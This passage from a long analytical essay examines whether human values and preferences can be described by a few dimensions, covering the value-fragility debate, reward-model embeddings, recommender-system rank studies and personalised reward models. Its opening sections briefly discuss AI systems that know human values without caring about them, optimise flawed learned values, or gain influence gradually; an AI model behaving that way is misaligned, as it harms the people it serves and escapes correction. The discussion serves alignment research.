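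Holding both that value is fragile and that people differ only slightly also has an awkward consequence. If every slight error were ruinous under strong optimisation, a future optimised for Ann's values might be nearly worthless to Dan. One possible reply is that people don't differ in the crucial components. This may be true, but it depends on which directions people differ in, which can't be inferred from the number of directions.

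### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2019), in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, doubted that the usual examples support such a strong conclusion. In most of them, someone lists values and forgets one. A system that learns from data makes different kinds of mistakes. A person describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a network trained on photographs rarely leaves them out, and its model of a face is usually close enough to satisfy us. Grace expected learned values to be imperfect in this milder way.

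Grace also pointed to the assumption that an AI would take over quickly and keep its values for ever, which would make even slightly wrong values disastrous. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the influence grows. She was not convinced that imperfectly aligned AI would be worse than the misaligned processes that already shape the world.

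The most popular reply, from the researcher John Wentworth, was that "slightly wrong" has no meaning until someone specifies how to measure distance. Two descriptions of value that look similar to a person may be far apart in a network's internal representation, and vice versa. Others answered that machine learning is good at acquiring suitable measures of similarity. Nate Soares of MIRI objected to the comparison with faces because, he said, the images that a network scores as most face-like look monstrous. A network can be right about ordinary faces and badly wrong about the highest-scoring ones. Grace's analogy is therefore reassuring for an assistant that picks among a few ordinary answers, but much less so for a system that searches widely for the highest score. Formal results on omitted features describe the second situation.

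### Whether language models already supply the shared part

When Grace wrote, the idea that a network could learn values the way it learns faces was mostly a guess. People could test it on GPT-4 after OpenAI released the model in March 2023. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that researchers at MIRI should now think alignment is easier than they once thought.

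His argument depends on distinguishing three things. A system may *know* what people value, meaning the information is somewhere inside it. It may provide a *scoring function*, which people can query to find out how good an outcome is. And it may *act* on those values. A system that knows what people value might lie or stay silent, so knowing does not guarantee a scoring function, and a system that provides one might still not act on those values.

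Barnett claims that GPT-4 can serve as the scoring function, because its answers about whether an outcome is good or bad are about as reliable as an average person's and anyone can read them. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he grants that MIRI never expected AI to lack an understanding of them. But he cites earlier writings in which MIRI researchers treated obtaining such a function as a hard problem. Yudkowsky wrote of the judgements a person would make that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small", and Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be no easy task.

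Soares recalled instead that people had assumed an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value, and had thought the hard part was making it care. He also replied that the difficulty in specifying values was always to single out something that remains good when a powerful system optimises for it, and that everyday judgement, such as knowing what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, is easy. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, did concede that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would so soon handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4.

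Barnett and MIRI's researchers disagree partly because they use "human values" differently. Barnett means the judgements that ordinary people make when asked. MIRI's researchers often mean what people would want if they knew much more and had reflected much longer. Nobody can look that up, and a model trained on ordinary judgements may or may not approximate it. Barnett considers matching these reflective values too high a standard for merely avoiding catastrophe.

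The two sides disagree less about compactness than they seem to. If Barnett is right, someone who has GPT-4 can specify a serviceable version of the shared part of human values in one sentence, by asking which of two outcomes is better, but the sentence can be that short because the model is large. Barnett concludes that the complexity of value is a reason to have AI learn values instead of programming them by hand, and that it implies little about how hard alignment is. His evidence suggests that the shared part is easy to obtain, at least for ordinary cases, but doesn't establish how long its description is.

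People still disagree about how hard it is to turn a model's information about human values into a scoring function. In the comments on *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, one side argues that a module in the AI may represent a value without anyone being able to specify that value as the AI's goal. The other side asks why specifying it should be hard when the model already contains the information.

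Whether a model acts on human values is a separate question from whether it can score outcomes, and it rests on different evidence. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers whether GPT-4 only predicts human morality without caring about it. He finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalises, though he adds that this does not settle what smarter systems will do. A year after his original post, he called his wording careless and restated the main point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually do what users mean, without the ruinous literalness of the old thought experiments. That claim is about the models of 2023 and 2024, mostly in conversation.

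In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) takes up the same step in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that will lead to disaster. Carlsmith agrees that alien motives are harder to predict in new situations, but he thinks it is somewhat reassuring if today's systems behave acceptably in unfamiliar cases despite such motives. On his view, an AI might act safely without containing a faithful copy of human values, in which case the length of the copy would matter less than either side has supposed.

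### How many directions the shared part needs

One can at least ask how many directions in a given embedding matter for judging answers. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) pooled 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, without recording who made each one. For each comparison, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most, and used each direction and its opposite as reward functions.

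The first direction did about as well as a reward function trained on the same data. On RewardBench, which tests chat, safety and reasoning, it picked the better answer 73.5% of the time with a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 73.3% for the trained function. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 86.9% and 86.2%.

Luo and colleagues next combined 50 directions and their opposites, setting the weights separately for each category of question from 5 or 15 examples. The table below also includes RPR, a second benchmark, whose categories include humour and scientific rigour.

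| Model and benchmark | One trained function | 100 random directions (better of two kinds) | 50 components, both senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| 2 billion, RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| 8 billion, RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| 8 billion, RPR | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |

Adding directions beyond these 50 helped little, although the embeddings have 2,048 dimensions in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger. Most of the directions that did well on their own were among the first 40.

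The method can't show that shared values have about 50 dimensions. Principal component analysis multiplies each difference by itself, which cancels the sign, so reversing every choice in the dataset would produce exactly the same components. The components describe how the answers vary. Preferences enter mainly through the examples that set the weights and through the two networks, which were already reward models before the decomposition. Luo and colleagues derive a link between the components and preference learning, which they call approximate. The link is weaker than that, because the derivation leaves a constant unspecified, and the constant works out as −¼, which leaves a reward of zero as the only solution.

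The random directions are another reason for caution, because with the smaller model they account for about 70% of the improvement over the trained function. Much of the benefit there seems to come from having many adjustable directions, regardless of which directions they are. With the larger model, random directions account for about a third of the improvement on RPR and none on RewardBench.

The experiment is more informative about context. Its "users" are categories of question, so the weights can differ between jokes and scientific explanations even if everyone agrees about both. A shared part that covers many situations may therefore need dozens of directions in an embedding, while people's deviations need only a few. Extra directions helped less with the larger model, perhaps because a better network does more of the processing before the final weighting. If so, the number of directions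 partly reflects how the engineers divided the processing between the network and the last layer. Even 50 directions of 4,096 numbers each contain only 204,800 numbers, compared with 8 billion in the network.

### What an assistant gains from compactness given a shared model

Even if people's values take a long description and only the differences between them can be described briefly, an assistant can still do nearly everything that the builders of personalised reward models want. It can learn a new user's weights from a few questions and store them in 16 bytes, whether or not human values are simple.

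A good shared model also covers much that an assistant would otherwise have to ask the user. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, somebody wishes for their mother to be farther from a burning building but doesn't specify that she should arrive alive. An assistant with a good shared model would not need to be told. The user's eight weights might govern how bluntly the assistant gives the news, or how much detail it adds.

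An error in the shared part of the model affects every user, and correcting it there fixes it for all of them at once. Users cannot remove the error by answering more questions if their answers only adjust eight weights along directions that do not affect it. Tests of how well the model distinguishes between users will also miss such errors. To find them, developers have to include options that people agree in rejecting, such as the poisoned toast, and check that the model rejects them for every user.

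If the developer retrains the network, however, a user's old eight numbers may no longer describe that user's preferences, and the assistant has to fit them again, either from the user's stored comparisons or from answers to new questions.

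## How many dimensions consumer ratings have

Consumer ratings are a good way to test whether a few numbers are enough to describe how people differ, because the data are plentiful and researchers have been counting dimensions in them for more than 25 years. Their counts range from two to several thousand, largely because they were counting for different purposes.

### Jokes, films and music

Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues (2001), in *Eigentaste*, studied Jester, a website that recommends jokes. Every new user first rated the same ten jokes on a scale from −10 to 10, so the table of these ratings had no gaps, unlike most tables of ratings. Goldberg and colleagues subtracted each joke's average rating, divided by its standard deviation, and applied principal component analysis. The first two directions explained nearly half of the variance. They would have explained only a fifth if the ratings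 of the ten jokes had been unrelated, so people's senses of humour share some structure.

The next step was to group users by their position on the two directions and predict that people would like the jokes their group liked. These predictions were wrong by 3.7 points on average. Using each joke's average rating as the prediction for everyone gave an average error of 4.1 points, so the two directions reduced the error by 8%. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the two directions explain about 15% of the variance in these ratings, far less than half. The two directions were fitted to ten jokes, and they describe those jokes much better than they predict other ratings.

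Nobody could say what the two directions meant. They may partly reflect some users' tendency to rate everything high, because Goldberg and colleagues subtracted each joke's average but not each user's. The researchers left tests with more dimensions to future work, so the study shows that two dimensions are useful but not that two are enough.

They did notice that consensus can easily be mistaken for structure. An earlier project, GroupLens, had found high correlations between people's ratings of jokes in an internet newsgroup and concluded that people generally agree about humour. But 75% of those jokes had the lowest possible rating. As with the burnt toast, agreement about the bad jokes raised every correlation.

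Film ratings became the standard test in October 2006, when Netflix published a large set of them for a contest with a million-dollar prize (*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, 2012). Koren and colleagues, who were on the winning team, wrote that factor models usually have 20 to 100 factors. The first two factors in the Netflix data are easy to recognise. One runs from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones.

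The offsets for films and users account for much of the variation in ratings, and these factors cover only what remains. Koren (2009) reports in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that the team's first improvement in the final year was to its baseline predictions, which are built from these offsets, and that this also improved its factor models. The winning entry combined more than 100 sets of predictions rather than relying on a single short list of factors.

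Shenfeld and colleagues cite evidence from music for their low-dimensional assumption. In 2011, Rentfrow, Goldberg (a different Goldberg) and Levitin published a model with five factors, which *Perceptual (but not acoustic) features predict singing voice preferences* lists as mellow, unpretentious, sophisticated, intense and contemporary. *Musical Preferences are Linked to Cognitive Styles* explains that the three researchers asked four separate samples to react to pieces of music rather than to genre names, which mean different things to different people. Several samples supported the model, which is a point in its favour, but the number five depends on the method. *Musical preferences of Brazilian high school students* reports that an earlier questionnaire about 14 broad styles had given four factors.

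More detailed questions reveal more differences in taste. Siebrasse and Wald-Fuhrmann (2023), in *You don’t know a person(’s taste) when you only know which genre they like*, surveyed 2,086 Germans about genres and their sub-genres. Among fans of a single genre, such as metal, they found four to six groups with distinct tastes. Some groups differed in how much they liked all the sub-genres, and others leaned towards or away from the mainstream ones. A questionnaire that asked for only one rating of metal would miss the second difference. Yet the same two contrasts appeared in every genre they studied, so each additional sub-genre need not add a new dimension.

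### Explained variance and good recommendations

A dimension can explain most of the variance in ratings but help little in choosing what to recommend. Suppose 1,000 readers rate 1,000 magazines. On 900 of them, readers differ only in whether they prefer pictures or text, so they rate each magazine either 4 or 6. The other 100 magazines each cover a different hobby. Every reader has one of these hobbies, with ten readers per hobby, and rates its magazine 10 and the other hobby magazines 5.

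If each hobby attracts equal numbers of picture-lovers and text-lovers, the preference for pictures or text explains 97% of the variance between readers. Representing the hobbies takes another 99 dimensions, which share the remaining 3%. An analyst might reasonably keep only the first dimension, but it contains no information about which hobby magazine is each reader's favourite.

Recommender systems have to find the hobby magazine. Rendle, Zhang, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested how many dimensions this takes in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*. Their method, iALS, learns from which items people chose. Like the personalised reward models, it predicts a score by multiplying a user weight by an item number for each dimension and adding the results. Training pushes the score towards 1 for items the user chose and, less strongly, towards 0 for all other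 items. A penalty keeps the weights and item numbers small.

On MovieLens 20M, with 136,677 people and 20,108 films, the best model had 2,048 dimensions. On the Million Song Dataset, with 571,355 people and 41,140 songs, it had 8,192. The gains began to level off at about 1,024 dimensions for films and about 8,192 for songs, and Rendle and colleagues suggest that the table of songs might have a very high rank. EASE, the only method that beat theirs on songs, places no limit on rank. They also cite several studies in which large models did well at predicting star ratings, including Koren and Bell's survey, *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*.

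Even with only 64 dimensions for films and 256 for songs, iALS beat the results that other researchers had published for the same method. Comparing these small models with larger ones may be unfair, because Rendle and colleagues chose the penalty that suited the largest model and used it for the others. An easier task also needs fewer dimensions. When the system only had to pick out one withheld item from among 100 random ones, raising the number of dimensions from 64 to 192 increased the success rate on a smaller MovieLens dataset from 72.2% to 73.0% and made no difference on Pinterest.

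Once the film vectors are fixed, the best film model uses a formula to compute a user's 2,048 numbers from the list of films that the user chose. The average person in the film data had rated 73 films. Since the numbers contain no information about the user beyond the list, the model doesn't show that a person's taste consists of 2,048 separate facts. The extra dimensions let the model distinguish between films finely enough to use the list. Given a shared model, a person can still be described compactly, but the description is a history of choices, and five or six weights would lose part of it.

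He, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Embedding Scaling in Collaborative Filtering*, varied the number of dimensions for four recommendation methods on ten datasets. On data from the clothing shop ModCloth, all four methods kept improving as dimensions were added, and one was still improving at 16,384. On MovieLens 100K, a simple factor model improved, got worse, recovered slightly and got worse again. Most of the observed peaks in performance were at 512 dimensions, well above the customary 32 to 128.

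He and colleagues attribute the first decline to noise. A small model can fit only the main patterns, while a larger one starts to memorise accidental clicks. A still larger model can accommodate those clicks with less harm to the rest of the fit, until it eventually overfits. When they left out the interactions that the model fitted worst, the decline shrank, and they could increase the model to 32,768 dimensions without a serious loss. This supports their explanation, but the filter also removes interactions that fit badly because the person has unusual tastes.

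MovieLens 100K has 943 users and 1,682 films. Goldberg and colleagues mention that Sarwar and others, using a MovieLens table of exactly that size in 2000, found that 14 dimensions worked best. But Sarwar's team had first filled the empty cells, about 95% of the table, with user and film averages, which left much less variety to find. A table with 943 rows can't have a rank above 943, so any change in accuracy beyond 943 dimensions must come from how the models train rather than from additional tastes.

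| Data | Dimensions | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Ten jokes on Jester | 2 | Explained nearly half of the variance (Goldberg and colleagues) |
| MovieLens, 943 users | 14 | Gave the best accuracy after filling the gaps with averages |
| Factor models in general | 20–100 | Usual size in 2009 (Koren and colleagues) |
| MovieLens 20M | 2,048 | Gave the best recommendations with iALS (Rendle and colleagues) |
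| Million Song Dataset | 8,192 | Gave the best recommendations with iALS (Rendle and colleagues) |
| ModCloth | 16,384 | One method was still improving (He and colleagues) |

### Who loses when the model is small

Two models with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in how well they serve unusual tastes. In *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) trained iALS models with different numbers of dimensions and found that those with few dimensions mostly recommended popular items to everyone. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed substantially in how much of the catalogue they recommended. This matters to people who make less popular things and, on a dating site, to people whom the system seldom shows to others.

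With one dimension, each item and each user has a single number. The sign of the user's number determines whether the items are ranked from highest to lowest or the reverse, so only two rankings are possible. With two dimensions, four items can appear in at most 12 of their 24 possible orders. Ohsaka and Togashi prove that, in general, a model with d dimensions can put n items in at most n^(2d) different orders.

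For 20,108 films and five dimensions, the limit is about 10^43 rankings, far more than the number of people on Earth, so a shortage of rankings is unlikely to be the problem. The more important question is whether they include the rankings people actually have, and Ohsaka and Togashi acknowledge that their bound does not settle this. Another of their theorems comes closer to answering it. If a user's numbers put every popular item above every obscure one, they must also put any item that is a blend of popular ones above every obscure one. Items similar to popular ones therefore tend to rank highly too, and an obscure item has little chance of ranking highly for the few people who would like it.

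Recommendations also influence which data the system collects next. Ohsaka and Togashi simulated this by training models on half of each user's history, showing every user 50 suggestions, adding those that matched the hidden half to the training data, and training again. On the film data, models with 128 or 256 dimensions began slightly behind one with 64 but overtook it in later rounds. On the song data, the choices collected with the 64-dimensional model kept coming from a small share of the songs. A later analyst could easily mistake such a narrow record for evidence that people have simple tastes.

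### Why large tables can look low-rank

Udell and Townsend (2017) argue in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* that even if a table of ratings is close to low-rank, this does not show that a few causes, such as genres, produced it. They support this with a theorem about tables in which hidden traits determine every entry.

The theorem assumes that each person i has a list αᵢ of hidden traits and each item j has a list βⱼ of hidden features. Each list contains N numbers, where N can be very large. Person i's rating of item j is f(αᵢ, βⱼ) for some function f. The lists must stay within a fixed distance R of zero, and f must be smooth, so that small changes in the features never make the rating jump. Formally, f has derivatives of every order, and those of order k are no larger than C·Mᵏ times the largest value of f, for some constants C and M.

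Udell and Townsend measure rank with a tolerance. They ask for the smallest rank that reproduces every cell to within ε times the largest value of f. For a table with m rows and n columns, the theorem guarantees that this rank is at most

r = 8 ln(m + n + 1) · (1 + 2(C_u + C_v + 1)/ε)²

rounded up, where C_u and C_v depend on f and on the range of the traits but not on the size of the table. As the table grows, the bound grows only with its logarithm.

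The proof has two steps:

1. Expand f as a Taylor series in the item's features. Each term is a number that depends on the person times a number that depends on the item, so the rating is approximately uᵢ · vⱼ for two very long lists. With 1,000 features there are about 42 billion terms up to the fourth power.
2. Shorten the lists with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Any p points, in a space of any size, can move into a space of about 8 ln(p)/δ² dimensions without changing the squared distance between any two of them by more than a fraction δ. Inner products follow from distances, so the ratings barely change. A random projection usually works, because each added dimension makes a large error in any given pair less likely, and the number of pairs grows only as p².

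A table of ratings can contain more patterns than there are causes behind it. Suppose each film has a single feature, say its level of violence, measured from −1 to 1. Each person's liking depends on that feature through their own smooth curve, whose derivatives never exceed 1 in absolute value. The first five terms of the curves' Taylor series reproduce every rating to within 2/5!, or about 0.017, so the table looks five-dimensional even though the films differ in only one feature.

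The bound grows logarithmically with the size of the table. For the simplest function, f = α · β, with lists of length one, C_u and C_v are both 1. With ε = 0.1, the bound is about 29,768 × ln(m + n + 1), so a table with a million people and a million items needs a rank of at most about 432,000. With a billion of each, the bound rises only to about 638,000, even if people have a billion independent traits.

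For a table the size of the Million Song Dataset, the formula gives a rank of about 397,000, but the table has only 41,140 columns, so its rank can't exceed 41,140. Udell and Townsend note that the theorem is informative only for sufficiently large tables. It therefore can't explain why anyone would find five or 50 dimensions in the datasets that people actually use.

The theorem is also weaker as an account of real ratings because C_u can depend on N, the number of traits. Udell and Townsend write that the rank grows slowly however many genres generated the data. That holds for weighted sums of bounded lists, but in general the assumptions allow C_u to be as large as C²·exp(NM²), which is in the hundreds of millions for 20 traits with C and M equal to 1.

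An approximation can also have only a small error in every cell and still miss most of the variance. If the birthday menu is enlarged to a million people, each of whom gives a 1 to a different dish and a 0 to the other 999,999, the table has a rank of a million. A companion theorem in the paper, which covers any square table, implies that about 104,000 patterns can reproduce every cell to within 0.1. But all the singular values of this table are equal, so the best 104,000 layers explain only about 10% of its sum of squares. Errors of up to 0.1 in a trillion cells can have a much larger sum of squares than the table's million 1s.

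The paper's numerical test has a similar weakness. Udell and Townsend placed people and items at random on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions and set each rating to exp(−‖α − β‖²). The approximate rank grew roughly logarithmically for the larger tables and looser tolerances. But random points on such a sphere are all nearly the same distance apart, so almost every rating is close to 0.135, with typical deviations of about 0.009. The loosest tolerance was 0.03. A table with 0.135 in every cell would come within that tolerance almost everywhere, so much of the low rank in this test again comes from the mean row.

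Despite these objections, a table's low rank does not by itself show how many causes produced it or what they are. This warning applies to comparisons as well as ratings, since *Ranking and synchronization from pairwise measurements via SVD* (2019) extends the reasoning to rankings in which an item's position varies smoothly with its characteristics.

### Selection, noise and regularisation

More ordinary processes can also make tastes look simpler than they are, in tables of any size. The most familiar is that people rate what they have already chosen. Suppose three horror fans would rate a film 5, 5 and 4, and seven other people would give it a 1. The variance of the ten ratings would be 2.9. If only the fans watch the film, the table contains just their three ratings, with a variance of 0.2, and omits most of the disagreement.

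Data on choices capture some of what ratings miss, such as the fact that someone avoids horror films. This may be one reason why iALS, which learns from choices, benefits from so many dimensions. Jester avoided the problem by having everyone rate the same ten jokes, and Goldberg and colleagues warn that ratings of familiar items alone can give a biased and incomplete picture of taste. But the Jester team still had to choose the jokes, just as political survey designers have to choose their questions. They tried to avoid highly offensive jokes, which might well have divided people along another line.

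Noise in ratings hides weak dimensions. Some of it arises because people's use of a rating scale drifts over time and, as Koren and colleagues point out, different members of a household may rate under one account. Suppose 1,000 people rate 100 dishes, each rating has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ten people share an aversion that lowers their ratings of ten dishes by one point. The aversion forms a layer with a singular value of √(10 × 10) = 10. Under random matrix theory, the threshold for detecting a layer in such a table is (1,000 × 100)^¼, or about 17.8. The aversion falls below this threshold, so the decomposition cannot separate it from chance. Yet someone who knew which people and dishes to examine could easily find the drop by averaging the 100 affected ratings, because the noise in that average has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

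Noise also inflates effective rank, so a ratings table can have a high effective rank even when an analyst can justify keeping only a few dimensions.

Regularisation, the penalty on large numbers that factor models use to avoid overfitting, removes weak dimensions even from perfect data. Suppose a table is complete and the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared user and item numbers. The best model is then the original decomposition with λ subtracted from every singular value and any negative results set to zero. When the four diners disagreed about burnt toast as well as heat, their remainder had singular values of 4.47 and 2. With λ = 2.5, these become 1.97 and 0, so the fitted model has one dimension even though the diners differ along two and their ratings contain no errors.

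A large model can therefore have a lower effective rank than its size suggests. Rendle and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing overfitting at 2,048 dimensions. They also found that the number of useful dimensions depended on the form of the penalty. Adding dimensions eventually stopped improving quality when every user and item had the same penalty, but it kept helping after they scaled the penalty to how often each user and item appeared.

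Training can also lower the rank unintentionally. In *embedding collapse*, the lists of numbers that a recommender learns end up nearly low-rank, with many singular values close to zero. *Expand More, Shrink Less* (2026) uses effective rank to measure this, and *RankUp* (2026) attributes part of the problem to sparse data in which a few items account for most of the activity. Both papers treat low rank as a defect to repair, because a collapsed model loses useful distinctions. These lists hold learned features rather than ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about tastes, but they show that a system can produce low rank even when the data contain more structure.

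### What accuracy on held-out ratings establishes

Doubts about where low rank comes from do not make the predictions any less accurate. Builders of recommender systems can accept all of these doubts and still answer that their models correctly predict choices that were not in their training data, which an artefact of the fitting procedure could not do.

Rendle and colleagues excluded 10,000 people from the film data and 50,000 from the song data during training. They then gave the model, iALS, 80% of each excluded person's history and tested whether its top 20 suggestions included items from the other 20%. iALS scored 0.395 for films and 0.309 for songs, where 1 is a perfect score. Recommending the most popular items to everyone scored 0.162 and 0.043. The model had learned its item vectors entirely from other people, so some patterns in their tastes must also hold for the people left out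 of training.

But this accuracy doesn't show that the overlap has few dimensions. The scores come from models with 2,048 and 8,192 dimensions, and EASE, which doesn't limit rank, scored even higher on songs, at 0.333. The accuracy also doesn't show that the dimensions correspond to anything in people's minds. Udell and Townsend call the prevalence of low rank good news for algorithm designers, who can use it without knowing its cause, and bad news for those who look for meaning in it.

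The held-out items also come from the same histories as the training data, so they are films that people chose to watch and songs that they chose to play. A suggestion that someone would have loved but never came across counts as an error. A model gets no credit for knowing what a person would refuse under any circumstances, because the data doesn't record refusals. An average over thousands of people also barely changes when the model serves a few of them badly. If ten users in 10,000 have an aversion that the model cannot represent, getting all ten completely wrong lowers the average score by at most 0.001.

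## Whether users of language models differ along a few dimensions

To learn how users of language models differ, researchers need many comparisons from each of many people, preferably with everyone comparing the same answers. Such data are expensive to collect, and much of the evidence therefore comes from simulated users. Researchers can use simulations to test whether a method finds low-dimensional differences where they exist, but not whether real people differ in this way, because the differences between simulated users are built into the simulation.

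### Simulated users

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on a dataset they call Attributes, which has seven attributes, each with two opposite traits, such as verbose and concise, or polite and rude. A simulated user likes one trait from each of two attributes, which gives 84 possible users. The researchers generated each user's choices by telling GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, which two traits to prefer and having it judge pairs of answers to 100 prompts.

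The users' preferences can be put in a table with a row for each of the 84 users and a column for each of the seven attributes. An entry is 1 if the user likes the attribute's first trait, −1 if they like the second, and 0 if they have no preference. The table's seven singular values are equal (√24 each), so its effective rank is exactly 7. Its mean row is zero because as many users like each trait as like its opposite. For example, twelve like polite answers and twelve like rude ones. A single reward shared by all users can therefore capture almost nothing useful about these attributes. Real people presumably agree more than this about rudeness, so the design gives personalisation an unusually large advantage.

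After 5, 10 and 20 answers from a new user, a language model judge chose PReF's responses over unpersonalised ones 77%, 83% and 85% of the time. When GPT-4 labelled the main directions of the fitted basis, some of its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the attributes in the design.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users. Ten reward models scored eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts, and a simulated user's score for an answer is a weighted average of the ten scores. The table of users' scores is the product of a table of weights with ten columns and a table of reward-model scores with ten rows, so its rank can't exceed ten, however many users there are. Because each user's weights add up to one, subtracting the mean row leaves a rank of at most nine.

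The weights are non-negative, as LoRe assumes. When most users followed a single reward model, LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices, compared with 86.4% for one reward model shared by all users. When users mixed the reward models more, the figures were 96.0% and 93.2%. These results confirm that LoRe can recover a mixture of ten reward functions when users' preferences are such mixtures.

Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as its length, its number of adverbs, and the number of its words that are synonyms of words in the prompt, which allows 8,192 possible users. After ten comparisons from a new user, a reward-feature model with 32 basis functions predicted about 70% of that user's choices. With at least 32 basis functions, the model was almost as accurate in populations with more mixed tastes. The users differed along only 13 dimensions,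 so the number of basis functions that works well can be considerably larger than the number of dimensions behind the choices.

In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the users, eight for one dataset and ten for PersonalLLM. They learned the basis from all but one, then used 50 comparisons to adapt to the one they had left out. The personalised model usually matched or beat the alternatives. However, the researchers had first removed every comparison in which two or fewer users disagreed with the majority. This is reasonable for testing whether a method can handle disagreement, but it means the results can't be used to estimate how often people disagree. Barreto and colleagues conjecture that the benefit would be larger for real individuals, because each reward model already averages over many people.

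The second PReF dataset is closer to real life. It starts from PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries who talked with 21 language models. PReF needs different people to judge the same prompts, which PRISM's design prevents. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o each participant's profile, including age, religion, values and preferred style of answer, and asked which of two answers the participant would prefer. They selected 2,262 controversial prompts and collected 50 simulated judgements for each pair of answers.

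On these data, PReF improved as the number of basis functions rose to six, and further functions helped much less. The strength of the layers in the training data also levelled off at about six. This number depends on the set-up, so it may not be the number of dimensions in people's preferences. Each user supplied 40 answers, and with a fixed number of answers, every additional weight makes the others harder to estimate. GPT-4o also simulated the choices, so two participants with similar profiles would tend to receive similar preferences even if the participants themselves would have disagreed.

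Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier work that found a high correlation between such simulated judgements and human ones. But in a newer study, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked three people and five language models which facts about a user should influence the answer to a prompt. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the people, and 0.30 between models and people. The models considered 40–60% of the facts relevant, while each person chose about 20%. This task differs from simulating a particular user, but if models from several companies resemble each other more than three people do, a population simulated by one model may well lack some human variety.

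### Twenty-eight volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT who worked mainly in science and engineering. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights on the dimensions it had learned from the simulated Attributes users. The other 15 choices were between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised one. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

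The researchers could not retrain GPT-4o, so to personalise an answer they had it rewrite its default answer many times, each time with a different random pair of traits. They then picked the version that scored best under the volunteer's weights. Only the personalised answers were revised, and revision may improve an answer for everybody. The volunteers may also have shared tastes that GPT-4o's default answers didn't meet, such as a liking for confident answers, in which case one set of weights could have served them all.

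Some volunteers preferred the revised answers almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. If the published interval reflects the spread of individual win rates, their standard deviation was about 25 percentage points, compared with the 12 or so that chance alone would produce with 15 comparisons each. (The paper's breakdown by person mentions 25 participants instead of 28, which makes little difference to this estimate.) So the volunteers probably did differ, but perhaps only in how much they like revised answers. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of attributes may not include what the indifferent volunteers cared about.

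The study did not ask volunteers to judge revisions chosen with another volunteer's weights, which would have helped to separate these explanations. If those revisions had done equally well against the default, the personal weights would have contributed nothing. Without that comparison, the 67% shows that volunteers liked PReF's answers better than GPT-4o's defaults, but not that the answers suited the individual.

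Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result with a different method. They gave language models facts about real users from their past conversations and asked for personalised answers. Three annotators compared these with generic answers, and 54.6% of the personalised answers did no better. Even the best two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only slightly above neutral on average. Language models used as judges gave higher ratings than the people did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.37. This is a reason to give less weight to the PReF results that rely on such judges, including an 80.2% win rate on the re-annotated PRISM data. However, the annotators were not the users themselves, so the study doesn't show whether those users would have liked the answers.

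### Annotators of summaries and conversations

For their tests on people, Bose and colleagues used existing datasets rather than generating answers, and checked whether LoRe could predict choices it had not seen. One dataset contains summaries of posts on Reddit, an online forum. The researchers kept the 40 annotators who had made at least 50 comparisons, learned the basis from 20 of them, and adapted it to the other 20 using 50 comparisons each. For PRISM, they used the participants' own choices and split 1,286 participants into two equal groups in the same way.

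| Data | Comparisons per person for learning the basis | One common reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 100 | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit summaries | 150 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The percentages are averages over both groups of people. On the summaries, LoRe beat the common reward by 5.6 points with 100 comparisons per person but by only 2.8 points with 150, because the common reward gained 3.7 points from the extra data and LoRe gained 0.9. The annotators had labelled an average of about 4,000 pairs each, and half were available for training, so the experiment used less than a tenth of the available training data. With more of it, the common reward might have caught up.

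LoRe's advantage may not come from the personal weights, either. A model with several basis functions and constrained weights may learn the shared part of people's preferences better from a small sample. As with the volunteers, the test doesn't compare a person's own weights with somebody else's. Still, of these tests, it provides the best evidence that real people differ in ways a few weights can capture, since the choices came from the same people whose preferences LoRe predicted.

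The PRISM result looks stronger but is harder to believe. New participants supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average, yet LoRe predicted their choices as accurately as those of the participants it was trained on (71.0% for both). The common reward was only 61.0% accurate for the new participants. PAL, the ideal-point method, was 70.8% accurate for the training participants but only 59.0% for new ones.

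### The formatting flaw

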